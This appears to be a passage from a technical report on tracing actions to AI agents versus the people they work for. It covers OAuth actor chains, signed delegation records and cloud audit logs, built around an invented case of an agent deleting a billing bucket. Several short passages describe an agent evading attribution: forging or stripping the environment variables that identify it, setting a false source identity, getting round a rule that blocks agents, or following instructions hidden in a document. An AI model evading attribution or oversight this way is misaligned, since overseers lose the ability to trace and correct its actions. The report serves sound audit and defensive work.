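Chhaya expected the objection that earlier actors in the chain are only informational, and answered that if a system can log a name, somebody will use it in an audit. That seems right about audit logs, whose readers have little other evidence. But the write-up's "critical" rating applies to systems that use the chain for access decisions, audits or other policy. An attacker must also control an intermediary and find an authorization server that doesn't compare the two tokens, and many servers may already refuse such a request under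 a company's own policy. Chhaya found the problem by reading the standard with the help of two AI systems, not by attacking a running product.

The write-up cites a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID login service, patched in July 2025, as a precedent for splicing. In a March reply, Jeff Lombardo instead attributed the flaw to the service wrapping its actor tokens in an unsigned token and the receiving system not checking which customer organisation an actor token came from. This makes the flaw weak evidence for splicing, although it does show that errors with actor tokens can be severe in practice.

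Another reply agreed that the gap exists but doubted one obvious fix, which is for the authorization server to require a "may_act" claim in Ana's token and reject any actor the claim doesn't list. An agent often discovers which other agents it needs only while working, so nobody can list them all in advance. The reply suggested that the agent return to the authorization server when it finds a new helper, so that the server can check its policy or ask the user. It also proposed requiring the audience of the subject's token to match the subject of the actor's token. The second exchange above would pass this check because the incoming token was addressed to tool-server.

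Chhaya wanted both checks. The audience check shows that the token was meant for this actor, and the "may_act" check shows that the subject's side has authorized that actor. Neither check helps if the authorized actor is compromised, as Chhaya concedes about "may_act" in the write-up.

### What a verifier could prove

Several proposals would add evidence to the chain itself. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines a "declared" and a "verified" version of an actor chain. In the declared version, the authorization server asserts the chain under common rules, and one identifier stays the same for the whole workflow. In the verified version, each actor also signs a proof of its own step. A running value called the commitment links these proofs, which makes any replacement of an earlier step detectable.

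An actor joins the chain only when it calls another service, not when it receives a token. The storage service in Ana's case would therefore not appear unless it called something else. A recipient can sign an acknowledgement that it accepted responsibility for a step. This matters in a dispute because the sender's signature doesn't show that the named recipient agreed to anything.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the "act" claim for identifying the current actor and adds a list of delegation records beside it. Each record gives the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time, and can also include the permissions, a short description of the task and a reference to the person's original consent. Permissions must not widen from one record to the next. The authorization server must sign every record, while the delegating agent's signature is recommended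 but optional.

If only the server signs, a verifier can prove that the server approved a transfer of authority from cleanup-agent to tool-server, but a compromised server could have invented the transfer. If cleanup-agent adds the optional signature, the server could not have invented it without the agent's private key. Liu and colleagues conclude that the delegating agent then cannot deny having authorized the transfer. This holds only while the key is secure, and it doesn't establish that a person wanted the transfer, because an agent following malicious instructions hidden in a document will also sign the record.

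Transaction tokens, defined in another OAuth draft, address the narrower problem of tracking a request inside one company's systems. When a request arrives, a central service issues a short-lived signed token containing a transaction identifier and details of the original request, and the internal services pass it along. This differs from the passthrough that MCP forbids, because the token's audience is the company's whole internal network. McGuinness designed the actor profile to use the same "act" structure in transaction tokens as in access tokens, so transaction tokens could also name Ana's agent. Investigators could then match log entries by the shared identifier instead of by time.

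The table compares what somebody holding the token could establish afterwards:

| Evidence | A verifier could prove | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Nested "act" under RFC 8693 | the last issuer asserted this chain | whether the earlier steps happened |
| Declared chain, Prasad and colleagues | an issuer asserted it under known rules for one workflow | whether the issuer was right |
| Verified chain, Prasad and colleagues | each actor's key signed its own step | who controlled the keys |
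| Server-signed records, Liu and colleagues | the server approved each transfer and its time | whether the delegating agent took part |
| The same records with both signatures | the delegating agent's key signed too | whether a person intended the task |
| Transaction token | requests inside one network belong to the same original request | which services handled it, unless they add themselves |

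The two signed versions are the strongest on premise 3, but with either one the investigator still can't tell whether Ana wanted the billing bucket deleted. Prasad and colleagues exclude the safety of the request's content from their scope, and a tool server with a bug could sign its step correctly while deleting the wrong bucket.

Agents also split their work, and a single chain of actors can't represent a job in which the cleanup agent calls three tool servers at once. Liu and colleagues cover only linear chains for now. Prasad and colleagues would produce a separate token for each branch and leave auditors to reassemble them. Both documents are drafts from June 2026 that expire in December unless renewed.

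Researchers have proposed other designs that pass the delegation history along with the task. *HDP* (2026) uses a single record that grows at each step and that anyone can verify offline, and contrasts this with RFC 8693, where each exchange produces a new token and needs a reachable authorization server. In *AIP* (2026), the person or system that starts the task signs a first block with the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each intermediate agent adds a signed block, and verification fails if a block widens the permissions. The last agent can add a block with a cryptographic hash of the result. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), each message includes a hash of the previous one, so the receiving agent can verify every step since the user's request and check that the sender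 and receiver are on the list of allowed agents.

As with a single token, all of these could help Ana's investigator only if somebody stores the record after checking it.

### What each hop discloses

A complete chain also shows every recipient who else took part. If the storage company is an outside firm, it learns which agents and tool vendors Ana's company uses. Prasad and colleagues offer three levels of disclosure: the full chain, as for an emergency change to critical infrastructure; a subset that the authorization server selects for each recipient, as for a regulated review of a merger; or only the current actor, as for a bank's processing of wire payments. In the merger, the name of an outside adviser's agent could be enough to reveal that a deal was under way.

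Leaving names out makes the chain less useful as evidence. A storage service that sees only tool-server can't apply a rule about earlier actors, and a short chain doesn't show that nobody else was involved. Chhaya objects that, under RFC 8693, a chain shortened for privacy looks the same as one an attacker tampered with, and suggests replacing each removed name with a signed statement that a step was removed. The commitment in the verified chains addresses part of this problem by letting an auditor check the hidden steps later, but only if the participants have kept their proofs and the auditor can obtain them.

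Task descriptions can disclose more than names. *AIP* requires each intermediate agent to state the purpose of its delegation, and Liu and colleagues allow a readable summary. An entry such as "delete storage that nobody has used for 30 days" would be direct evidence about premise 4 and probably settle whether Ana's instruction covered the billing bucket. It would also go to every service that received the full record.

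Ana's company could keep the full chain at its own authorization server and send the storage firm only the current actor and an identifier for looking up the rest. The storage firm would learn less about the company's internal arrangements. But if the two later disagreed about who deleted the bucket, the storage firm would have to ask the company for the evidence.

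## Role and session: what cloud audit trails record

Premise 2, that only one person holds the account a credential belongs to, is often false by design on the large cloud platforms, because engineers and programs do much of their work under shared roles. An investigator who finds a role's name in the log needs other fields to trace the role to Ana, and still others to tell Ana from her agent. How far to trust each field depends on who filled it in.

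### Taking on a role

Suppose that Ana's company keeps its billing reports on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. Ana has a user account there, but it can do very little by itself. The permission to delete storage belongs to a role called StorageAdmin. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* defines a role as an object with permissions assigned to it. A role has no password. A caller who already has some other identity takes it on ("assumes" it, in AWS's vocabulary) and has its permissions for a limited period, the role session. This happens in four steps:

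1. A program sends a request named AssumeRole to AWS's Security Token Service. It signs the request with Ana's own key, names the role it wants, and gives the session a name.
2. The service checks the role's trust policy, which lists who may take the role on, and finds that Ana may.
3. The service returns temporary credentials that expire after a set time.
4. The program signs its later requests with the temporary credentials, and AWS applies the role's permissions to them.

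An agent on Ana's laptop that can read her key can do all of this without her. A dozen colleagues and a backup program may also have their own sessions under StorageAdmin. Premise 2 is therefore false for the role, but it can still hold for a single session if only Ana's login could have started it.

### One CloudTrail entry, field by field

AWS's audit log is called CloudTrail. In the invented example, a shortened entry for the deletion might look like this:

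```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-10-07T14:02:11Z",
  "eventName": "DeleteBucket",
  "requestParameters": { "bucketName": "billing-reports" },
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2.42.7 md/command#s3api.delete-bucket",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/StorageAdmin/cleanup",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "StorageAdmin" },
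      "attributes": {
        "creationDate": "2026-10-07T13:40:02Z",
        "mfaAuthenticated": "false"
      },
      "sourceIdentity": "ana"
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Value here | Who sets it | Can the caller choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity type | AssumedRole | AWS | no |
| Role | StorageAdmin | AWS, from the AssumeRole request | only among roles that admit the caller |
| Session name | cleanup | the caller, in the AssumeRole request | yes, unless the role's policy requires a certain name |
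| Session issuer | StorageAdmin | AWS | no |
| Source identity | ana | the caller or the company's login service | within the limits an administrator sets |
| onBehalfOf | absent | AWS, from a statement by a login service | no |
| Access key ID | ASIAEXAMPLE | AWS | no |
| User agent | the AWS command-line tool | the calling program | yes |

The fields AWS fills in are the most reliable, but they mostly describe the role. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists ten general identity types, and none of them means "person" or "agent". The type "AssumedRole" covers actions by Ana herself, her agent, a virtual machine and a program in another company's account.

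For a role session, the session issuer is always the role. It is easy to mistake for whoever started the session, because of its name and because it contains a field called "userName". A role named after a person would make the mistake very likely, and one of AWS's sample entries has a role called Alice.

An investigator can find Ana's name more easily through the access key ID. The Security Token Service issued the ID with the temporary credentials, and CloudTrail also recorded it in the entry for the AssumeRole request, along with the user who signed it. The investigator can therefore match the two entries exactly, without relying on times. But AWS may omit the key ID or leave it blank for security reasons. If Ana's user account and the role are in different AWS accounts, the role's owner sees an entry of type "AWSAccount" and may have to ask the other account's owner who the caller was.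 The match also leads only to Ana's key, which her agent was using.

Two smaller fields can give a false impression that Ana was present. "creationDate" is the time when AWS issued the temporary credentials, here 22 minutes before the deletion. "mfaAuthenticated" concerns whether the user logged in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. A value of "true" would have been evidence of how Ana authenticated, not that she was still there at 14:02.

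The agent could have named its session "cleanup-agent", which would have separated its work from Ana's in every entry. But a program that sets no name gets a generated one, such as "botocore-session-1791380402", and an agent could also call its session "ana". An administrator can require a particular session name through the role's trust policy, but this does not ensure that the right program is using that name.

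CloudTrail has better information about software that runs inside AWS. For a program on Lambda, AWS's service for running small functions, the "inScopeOf" element can identify the function that received the credentials. If an outside vendor works in the account through AWS's temporary delegated access, "invokedByDelegate" contains the vendor's account number. AWS's example entry lists the customer's role and the vendor's account separately, so a reader can tell which company acted, but not which of its programs or agents.

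These fields don't necessarily identify a person. Teleport, which sells access-control software to address this problem, examined tool calls through AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. AgentCore includes a gateway that passes MCP tool calls to Lambda functions. Teleport reported in July 2026 that, by default, the gateway checks that a request has the right structure but doesn't pass on the caller's identity, so the function can identify AgentCore as its caller but not the user behind the request. Every user's request then runs under one role, and the trail contains entries such as "lambda-service-role called ListBuckets". This is the shared service account arrangement from the previous section, and premise 2 fails for the same reason.

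### Source identity when one role leads to another

Companies often divide their cloud into several AWS accounts, and a program may have to use one role to assume the next, which AWS calls role chaining. Chaining makes the audit trail harder to follow because each session has its own name, issuer and access key ID. AWS (2021) introduced source identity so that investigators would not have to piece together several log entries, perhaps from several accounts.

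Source identity is a text that the caller, or the company's login service on the caller's behalf, supplies when taking on a role. AWS then attaches it to every request in the session. Suppose that the bucket belongs to a separate billing account, so the agent has to go from StorageAdmin to a second role there:

| Field | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Role and session issuer | StorageAdmin | BillingMaintenance |
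| Session name | cleanup | month-end |
| Access key ID | ASIAEXAMPLE1 | ASIAEXAMPLE2 |
| Source identity | ana | ana |

AWS automatically carries the value over to the second request. If the agent tries to set a different one, AWS refuses the request. The agent can take on the second role only if StorageAdmin's permissions and BillingMaintenance's trust policy both allow source identity to be set. These rules are stricter than those for the OAuth actor claim, which any server along the way could drop without the request failing. Session tags, another kind of label that a caller can attach to a session, are less convenient because an investigator has to look for them in the entries for taking on the role.

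AWS doesn't check whether the text is true. It can be 2 to 64 characters long, with a few restrictions on symbols, and AWS leaves customers to control who supplies it. If the company's policy accepts any value, Ana's agent could write "bob", and AWS would carry Bob's name from role to role. AWS's guidance includes sample policies to prevent this. One lets a user take on a role only if the source identity equals the user's own account name. Another limits a critical role to two senior developers, Saanvi and Diego, whose names come from the company's login service.

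With a policy of that kind, source identity largely repairs premise 2, because an investigator can trace the use of a shared role to one person's login. In its announcement, AWS goes further and promises that administrators can find out "who is responsible for actions performed using IAM roles". (IAM, Identity and Access Management, is AWS's system of users and roles.) That claim is too strong for Ana's deletion. The source identity "ana" correctly shows whose key started the first session, but the agent was using the key.

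Under the strict policy, even an agent that tries to identify itself must write "ana", because AWS would reject "cleanup-agent". An administrator could accept a combined value such as "ana+cleanup-agent", since plus signs are allowed, but AWS could not check the part after the plus. It is probably simpler to keep the person in the source identity and put the agent in the session name, though a policy would then check only the person's name.

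CloudTrail doesn't capture the source identity when an AWS service acts for an employee who logged in through the company, so the agent could lose its source identity in the log by having such a service do the work. Also, nobody can switch to a role in AWS's web console if the role requires a source identity. Engineers who used to do so would have to use the command line or another program, where their requests look most like an agent's.

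### User-agent markers

A user agent is a line of text that a program sends to identify itself to a server. AWS's command-line tool sends its name and version, details of the computer and, in recent versions, the command. AWS's tools and software libraries also add text from certain environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. AWS_EXECUTION_ENV is meant for the environment in which the software runs, and AWS_SDK_UA_APP_ID is meant for an application's name.

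A coding assistant can therefore mark its requests by setting one of these variables before it runs a command. The open-source code for Amazon Q Developer's command-line assistant has done this by adding "AmazonQ-For-CLI" and a version number to AWS_EXECUTION_ENV. If Ana had used it, the user agent in her entry would have included that marker, and an investigator could have distinguished the assistant's deletion from one she typed in another window.

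A marker is a good clue, because there is no reason to hide an ordinary assistant and little reason for a person to pretend to be one. But anyone who controls the program can remove or forge the marker. Ana, for example, could set the variable by hand before deleting a bucket herself. A missing marker is only weak evidence that no assistant was involved, since many assistants may never set one. For example, an agent that clicks through the AWS console in Ana's browser would send the browser's usual user agent.

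### Passing on the user's identity

The "onBehalfOf" field is CloudTrail's closest equivalent to the subject of an OAuth token. Until November 2026 it depended on IAM Identity Center, AWS's login service for a company's employees. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes how, after an employee logs in to an application, the application obtains a statement with the employee's identifier from Identity Center and includes it in its AssumeRole request. CloudTrail can then log the identifier with each request in the session.

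The application can't simply type a colleague's name into "onBehalfOf", so the field is stronger evidence than a source identity set under a loose policy. It is less readable, though, because its value is a long identifier that somebody has to look up in the company's directory.

If the cleanup agent had been an application of this kind, with a role that nothing else used, the entry would have identified both the agent, by its role, and Ana, by "onBehalfOf". AWS services that base access on individual users would also have applied Ana's permissions, while others would have applied only the role's. So "onBehalfOf" can mean that AWS checked Ana's permissions or only that it recorded her identity, depending on the service.

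A CloudTrail entry can lack "onBehalfOf" even when a user was behind the request. AWS (2024) announced that every service using version 1.09 or later of the entry format logs the user's identifier in that field, but AWS warns in its guide that not all services log it. Both statements can be true if some services still use an older version. Each entry includes its version, so an investigator can check which one applies.

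### AWS's extension of November 2026 and Steele's demonstration

AWS calls this passing-on of the user's identity "trusted identity propagation", and it extended the feature in late November 2026. On 1 December, Aidan Steele's *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (2026) showed how a company can use the extension to get an agent's name into CloudTrail. In his log entry, the "onBehalfOf" field contains a user from a login service that Steele runs himself, rather than one from Identity Center, as in older entries. The entry also has a new element, "transactionContext", with further details that the login service supplied.

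Steele, who writes a blog about AWS, was interested in agents that run on engineers' laptops and use the engineers' access. That is Ana's situation. His solution works as follows:

1. An agent runs an AWS command, and the AWS command-line tool asks Steele's program for credentials.
2. The program looks for environment variables that agents set when they start other programs. Amp sets AMP_THREAD_ID, Claude Code sets CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID, and Codex sets CODEX_THREAD_ID.
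3. The program reports what it found to Steele's login service, over a connection that requires a private key. The Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected part of its hardware, holds this key, and only Steele's signed program can use it.
4. The login service issues a signed token with the user, the agent and the agent's session.
5. AWS accepts the token, returns temporary credentials for a role, and adds the details to the log entries.

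For a test request, the relevant part of the entry looked like this, slightly shortened:

```json
"onBehalfOf": {
  "subject": "aidan",
  "subjectType": "user"
},
"transactionContext": {
  "IdentityProvider": {
    "agent": "amp",
    "agent_session": "T-01a23088-...",
    "agent_evidence": "env"
  }
}
```

The full entry also had the laptop's serial number and the session name "aidan@amp". A reader can see whose access the request used, which agent made it and in which conversation. With an entry like this for the billing bucket, Ana's company could look up the conversation, if somebody had kept it, and read what she had asked for. This would give the company evidence about premise 4 that it had traced from the deletion.

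Steele's program also encrypts the credentials it stores on the laptop with another key from the Secure Enclave, so that an agent can't just read them from the disk. The result of the agent check is part of the encryption, so credentials stored for Ana shouldn't open when the program detects an agent.

The strength of the entry as evidence depends on a series of statements, each relying on the one before. AWS can check that the token came from Steele's login service. The login service can check that the report came from his program, and Apple's App Attest, available on Macs since macOS 27, gives servers another way to verify that a copy of a program is untampered. But the program detects the agent from environment variables, which is what "env" means in the entry. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" and explains that a malicious agent could start a tool with a clean environment and detach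 it from its parent process, in which case the command would look like Aidan's own.

Steele doesn't discuss the opposite forgery, which seems just as easy. Ana could set AMP_THREAD_ID by hand, delete the bucket and point to an entry that names Amp. The login service would sign that claim too, and she would be exposed only if someone looked for the conversation and found that it didn't exist or didn't contain the command. The entry is good evidence if neither she nor the agent was trying to mislead anyone, which is usually the case when a bucket is deleted by accident.

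The same weakness affects another use Steele suggests, a rule that lets a person read certain files but blocks that person's agent. The rule would stop an ordinary agent but not one that had a reason to get around it, and an agent trying to finish its task may come across the trick without any malice. Steele says he designed the tool more to improve operations than to lock things down, and suggests it could also ask for a fingerprint before releasing credentials for sensitive roles. A fingerprint would show that Ana was present when the session started, but the agent could keep using the credentials until they expired.

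The code was also a quick demonstration. An AI system wrote all of it, Steele hadn't reviewed it closely, and the published entry records a harmless request asking AWS for the caller's identity. The names "agent" and "agent_session" seem to be his own choice, so another company might use different ones, and an investigator couldn't run the same search on both trails. A shared format such as the OAuth actor profile would solve that if login services and AWS adopted it. AWS has since announced a more direct approach, IAM for Agents, which allocates a verifiable identity to every agent and sub-agent, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). The next section covers such identities.

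### Google Cloud: impersonating a service account

On Google Cloud, the usual counterpart to taking on a role is what Google calls service account impersonation. A caller with the right permission asks Google for a short-lived access token that belongs to a service account, and then works with that account's permissions. The name conflicts with the vocabulary of RFC 8693, in which the receiving system can't see an impersonator. Google's log can show both parties:

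```json
"authenticationInfo": {
  "principalEmail": "storage-admin@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com",
  "serviceAccountDelegationInfo": [
    { "firstPartyPrincipal": { "principalEmail": "ana@example.com" } }
  ]
}
```

The first address is the service account whose permissions allowed the deletion. The list underneath identifies whoever obtained the token. If one service account impersonates another, the list can have several names, in the order the delegations occurred. Google fills in these fields from the credentials callers presented, so unlike an AWS source identity, they don't depend on text that the customer has to police.

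This makes it possible to test premise 2 even when many people use one service account. The list doesn't identify the agent if the agent started from Ana's login, because the list then contains Ana. If the agent started from its own service account, the list contains that account instead of Ana. If a program runs on a virtual machine with the service account attached, there is no impersonation and therefore no list. The build tools in the first section ran this way.

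Google's log also has a field for the user agent, "callerSuppliedUserAgent". The caller provides this value, and Google states that it doesn't authenticate the contents. Another field, "serviceAccountKeyName", can identify the long-lived key a program used to log in as the service account, if it used one. This helps tell programs apart only if each has its own key.

The request for the short-lived token is a separate event. Google treats it as data access, which most of its services don't log unless the customer turns logging on. An investigator may therefore have the deletion with Ana's name in the list but no record of when the session began. For privacy, Google also removes the caller's email address from entries for read-only requests that it refused for lack of permission. An investigator would want those addresses if an agent had repeatedly tried to read resources it wasn't allowed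 to access.

### Microsoft: sign-in logs and activity logs

In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a role is a set of permissions that an administrator assigns to a user or program, so nobody takes on a second identity to use it. When Ana deletes storage, the log records her as the actor, so premise 2 is less of a problem than on AWS. The evidence about who was using her login is in two separate places.

The sign-in log of Microsoft Entra ID, the login service for Azure and Microsoft's office software, separates interactive sign-ins, in which a user supplies a password or another factor, from non-interactive ones, in which a program gets a new token on the user's behalf without prompting them. Sign-ins by applications and by managed identities (accounts that Azure gives to programs and whose secrets it manages) have their own categories. An agent that uses the login Ana left on her laptop would probably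 produce non-interactive sign-ins in her name. So would her email program, which renews its tokens all day, so the category shows that software obtained the token but is little help in telling whether that software was an agent.

The other place is the Azure activity log, which records operations on the company's cloud resources. Its "caller" field contains the user's login name, or an identifier if the caller is an application. Its "claims" field contains details from the token, including the client application's identifier. Users don't type in either value. But everybody who uses Azure's command-line tool has the same client identifier, so a deletion that Ana typed and one that her agent ran through the tool would match in both fields. If a tool server exchanges Ana's token through Microsoft's "on-behalf-of" procedure, the server's client identifier replaces the original one, and the log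 no longer identifies the agent.

Managed identities bring premise 2 back. Azure can create one for a single resource, such as a virtual machine, and delete it along with that resource. It can also create a standalone identity that an administrator attaches to many machines. A log entry for a shared identity shows only that some program on one of those machines acted.

The Microsoft Graph activity log records requests that programs make through Microsoft Graph, the interface for reaching email, files and directory data. Each entry has separate fields for the user, the application and the user agent, and an identifier that links the request to its sign-in. The user field is empty when an application acts in its own right, which helps to distinguish a background program from one that works for Ana. A company has to switch this log on and decide where to store it. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which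 gives agents their own identities in the login service, would let an entry name the agent as well.

### What the trails leave out

These trails do not normally contain the agent's prompts or reasoning, because the cloud provider receives only the agent's requests. The agent's software keeps those records on Ana's laptop or with the company that supplies the agent, and they can be lost long before the log entry is. A session identifier like the one in Steele's entry is therefore useful only while a record of the conversation exists.

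The trails may also lack the actions that did the damage. By default, CloudTrail records management events, such as creating or deleting a bucket, but it records data events, such as reading or deleting a file inside one, only if the customer turns them on for an extra charge. AWS only lets users delete empty buckets, so the agent must have deleted the billing reports first. With the default settings, Ana's company would have a record of the bucket's deletion but not of the files' deletion.

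The missing data events also matter to premise 4. The agent presumably listed the files and checked their dates to decide that nobody had written to the bucket for weeks. If it looked at the wrong folder, or received only the first page of a long list, the data events could reveal the mistake. Without them, the investigator has only the agent's account of what it checked.

Google Cloud makes a similar distinction, and also requires a bucket to be empty before anyone can delete it. Azure records changes to a storage account in the activity log, but customers must arrange to collect logs of operations on individual files. A single logged operation can delete an Azure storage account and everything in it, so the trail would include the deletion request but no list of what was lost.

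Even a company that has switched on data events may have done so for only some of its storage. Sim, which makes software for building agents, advises users to read a trail's selectors, the settings that decide which events it captures, before treating its history as complete. NHIMG's *Claude Platform on AWS raises new cloud IAM control gaps* gives similar advice about workspaces where companies run Anthropic's models through AWS, warning that someone could alter an agent's skills, or an agent could behave oddly, without leaving the evidence an investigator needs. Both are secondary sources, but a customer can check this in a few minutes by reading a file from a test bucket and searching the trail for the entry.

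Evidence can also expire. A customer who has never set up a trail can search only CloudTrail's event history, which covers management events from the last 90 days. If an auditor asks in February about a bucket that disappeared in October, both the deletion and the AssumeRole entry that led to Ana may be gone. Turning on data events then would record only later activity. If the agent had only copied the billing reports to an outside address, the default trail might have shown just a StorageAdmin session that began at 13:40, with no recorded actions.

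## An identity for the agent itself

A company that doesn't want agents to work under employees' names can run them under a service account, and often picks an existing one, such as the build tools' account in the first section. An auditor then can't trace the log entry for the deleted bucket to a particular program or to Ana.

The account's name can also mislead someone reading the log. *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026) gives "agentcore-bot" as an example of what CloudTrail might record for an agent's request. A reader could easily take this for the name of one agent, although any number of people's requests may run under it.

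A shared account also needs every permission that any of its programs needs, so an unusual request can succeed and look ordinary. If a reporting program tried to delete a bucket under its own account, the storage service would probably refuse. Under the build tools' account, which might delete temporary buckets all day, the deletion would succeed and go unnoticed. Disabling the account, the obvious response if someone did notice, would also stop the company's software builds.

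### How many companies can tell agents from people

Shared accounts seem to be common. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under a person's identity, and 52% use workload identities, which belong to running programs. These shares add up to more than 100%, so many organisations must use more than one arrangement. In the same survey, 68% can't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

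The alliance, an industry body for cloud security, ran the survey online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Aembit benefits from alarming figures, so the exact wording matters. *AI Agent Overload* (2026), a Security Point Break blog post about the survey, describes the 68% as organisations that cannot "very clearly" distinguish agents from people. If "very clearly" was the top answer on a scale, the 68% includes companies that can tell them apart fairly well, and the share that can't do it at all may be much smaller.

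The figures about accounts are probably more reliable, because which account an agent uses is a fact rather than an opinion. But each respondent answered for a whole organisation, and a third didn't know how often their organisation changed its agents' credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a separate industry source in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right. The questions differ, but in both sources a little under half of organisations use shared credentials.

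In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted with the identity software company Strata, only 28% of organisations can reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all environments. A company that can trace everything except one old database would have to answer no, but a company that can trace every action only to build-tools@example.com could answer yes. The share of companies that could trace the deleted bucket to Ana could therefore be higher or lower than 28%. In the same survey, 21% keep a real-time registry of their agents.

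The Cloud Security Alliance also warns, without giving a figure, that many organisations can't reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor. A sponsor is the person who answers for an agent, and may not be the person who started it. If Ana's manager set up the cleanup agent for the whole team, the manager could be its sponsor even though Ana asked it to remove unused storage. The Alliance recommends that each meaningful action be attributable to an agent's identity, the person or system that initiated the action, the authorization in force at the time, and the environment where the agent ran.

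### Which thing counts as one agent

If Ana's company decides to give each agent its own identity, it has to decide what counts as one agent. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish a model, a configured agent, a running workload, and the authority that somebody has delegated to any of these. To read a log, it helps to divide the software a little more finely:

- The model is the trained network, which many products may share.
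- The product is what a vendor sells, such as a coding assistant.
- The deployment is the product as one operator has set it up, with particular instructions, tools and permissions.
- The run is one execution, usually for one task.
- A sub-agent is a helper that a run starts for part of its task.

A log entry could name any of these candidates. The table shows how each one works for an agent that is copied, one that is updated, and one that has finished and disappeared before the investigation starts.

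| The identity names | After copying | After an update | After the agent is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | all copies share it | a new model gets a new name, but new instructions don't show | it leads to the model's developer |
| the product | every customer's copies share it | the name usually stays the same | it leads to the vendor |
| the deployment | copies with the same setup share it | the name stays unless the operator changes it | it leads to the operator's configuration |
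| the run | each copy has its own, if it starts separately | it covers one period, so the operator can look up the version | it leads to the task, if the operator kept a record |
| the sub-agent | each has its own, if the software asks for one | the same as for a run | it also needs a record of the run that started it |

Copying is the hardest problem for a model or product identity. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an operator can run the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in many places at once, and that nobody can enforce one identity per copy without tying the identity to hardware. A private key inside a security chip can tie an identity to one machine because the key can't leave it, but two copies on the same laptop could both use the chip. Even a run's identity can become ambiguous if somebody copies a virtual machine while the agent on it is working, because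 both machines then continue with the same credential and memory of the task.

Updates can mislead an investigator who tries to reproduce an incident. Suppose the agent deletes the billing bucket on Monday, and the vendor changes the underlying model on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the investigator gives the agent the same request, and it asks for confirmation before deleting anything. The log shows the same deployment name on both days, so the investigator could conclude that the agent asked Ana for confirmation on Monday too. Recording the model version and a fingerprint of the agent's instructions would prevent that mistake, but the test still wouldn't be conclusive, because a model can produce different outputs from identical inputs.

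Agents often disappear quickly. A cloud service may start the cleanup agent in a new container, a sealed environment for running one program, and delete the container when the task is done. A log entry that names "run-7f3a" is then useless unless the operator stored something like this:

```json
{
  "run": "run-7f3a",
  "parent_run": null,
  "deployment": "cleanup-agent",
  "model_version": "example-model-4.2",
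  "instructions_fingerprint": "9c41...",
  "started_by": "ana@example.com",
  "sponsor": "storage-lead@example.com",
  "started": "2026-10-07T13:40:02Z",
  "ended": "2026-10-07T14:09:45Z"
}
```

With this record, the storage service needs to log only the deployment and the run. The deployment name lets somebody search for everything the cleanup agent has done. The run identifier shows that this execution used the credential, which bears on premise 3. It also leads to the conversation in which Ana gave her instructions, which bears on premise 4.

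Sub-agents need their own identifiers when their instructions differ. If the cleanup agent starts four sub-agents and one deletes the billing bucket, the investigator wants to know what the cleanup agent told that one. But sub-agents are often separate conversations that share a process and a token. The services they call can't tell them apart unless the program running them gets a separate credential for each, or at least labels each one's requests.

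A model's name belongs in the operator's record more than in the storage log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* ranks the parties to a request from the human user through the operator, main agent and sub-agents to the tool. The ranking has no separate place for a model, which makes sense because the same model can work for thousands of operators and hold no permissions anywhere. The model's name would be useful for other purposes, such as finding out whether one version deletes things by mistake more often than others.

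### Naming a running program

Engineers already have a way to name running software without giving it a password. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is an open standard for workload identities. A typical setup works like this:

1. The program asks an identity service on its machine for a credential.
2. The service checks facts about the program, such as which container it came from and which system account it runs under.
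3. If these match a rule that an administrator registered, the service issues a short-lived certificate or token with a name, such as spiffe://example.com/agents/cleanup.
4. The program presents the credential, and the receiving service checks it and can log the name.

Otsuka and colleagues assess ten standards and documents, and rate only SPIFFE and the related work of the IETF's WIMSE group, which they treat as one entry, as ready for production. SPIFFE credentials expire automatically, so an agent's identity doesn't stay valid long after its container is gone. An agent's SPIFFE name distinguishes one run from another only if the operator includes a run identifier in it or records which certificate each run received.

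SPIFFE works less well on Ana's laptop, where an agent often runs under her system account and starts ordinary tools such as the AWS command-line program. The deletion request then comes from the same program and account that Ana uses, so an identity service that checks only those two facts would give her and the agent the same name. Steele's demonstration in the previous section had the same problem and relied on the environment variables that agents set when they start other programs.

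A workload identity also leaves out the person. Otsuka and colleagues mention a draft, submitted to the WIMSE group, that would add dual-identity credentials and rules for managing an agent from enrolment to retirement. They note that the draft leaves important security questions open.

### Naming the agent with the person

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three tokens that identify the person and the agent separately. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its properties. The third, a delegation token, refers to both and sets out what the agent may do for the user. A service that stored all three could log Ana, the cleanup agent and the terms of her delegation.

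Those terms could help with premise 4. South and colleagues also want software to translate permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can inspect. If Ana wrote "delete unused storage, but nothing that belongs to billing" and the rule omitted the exception, an investigator could compare the two and find the error before the agent started.

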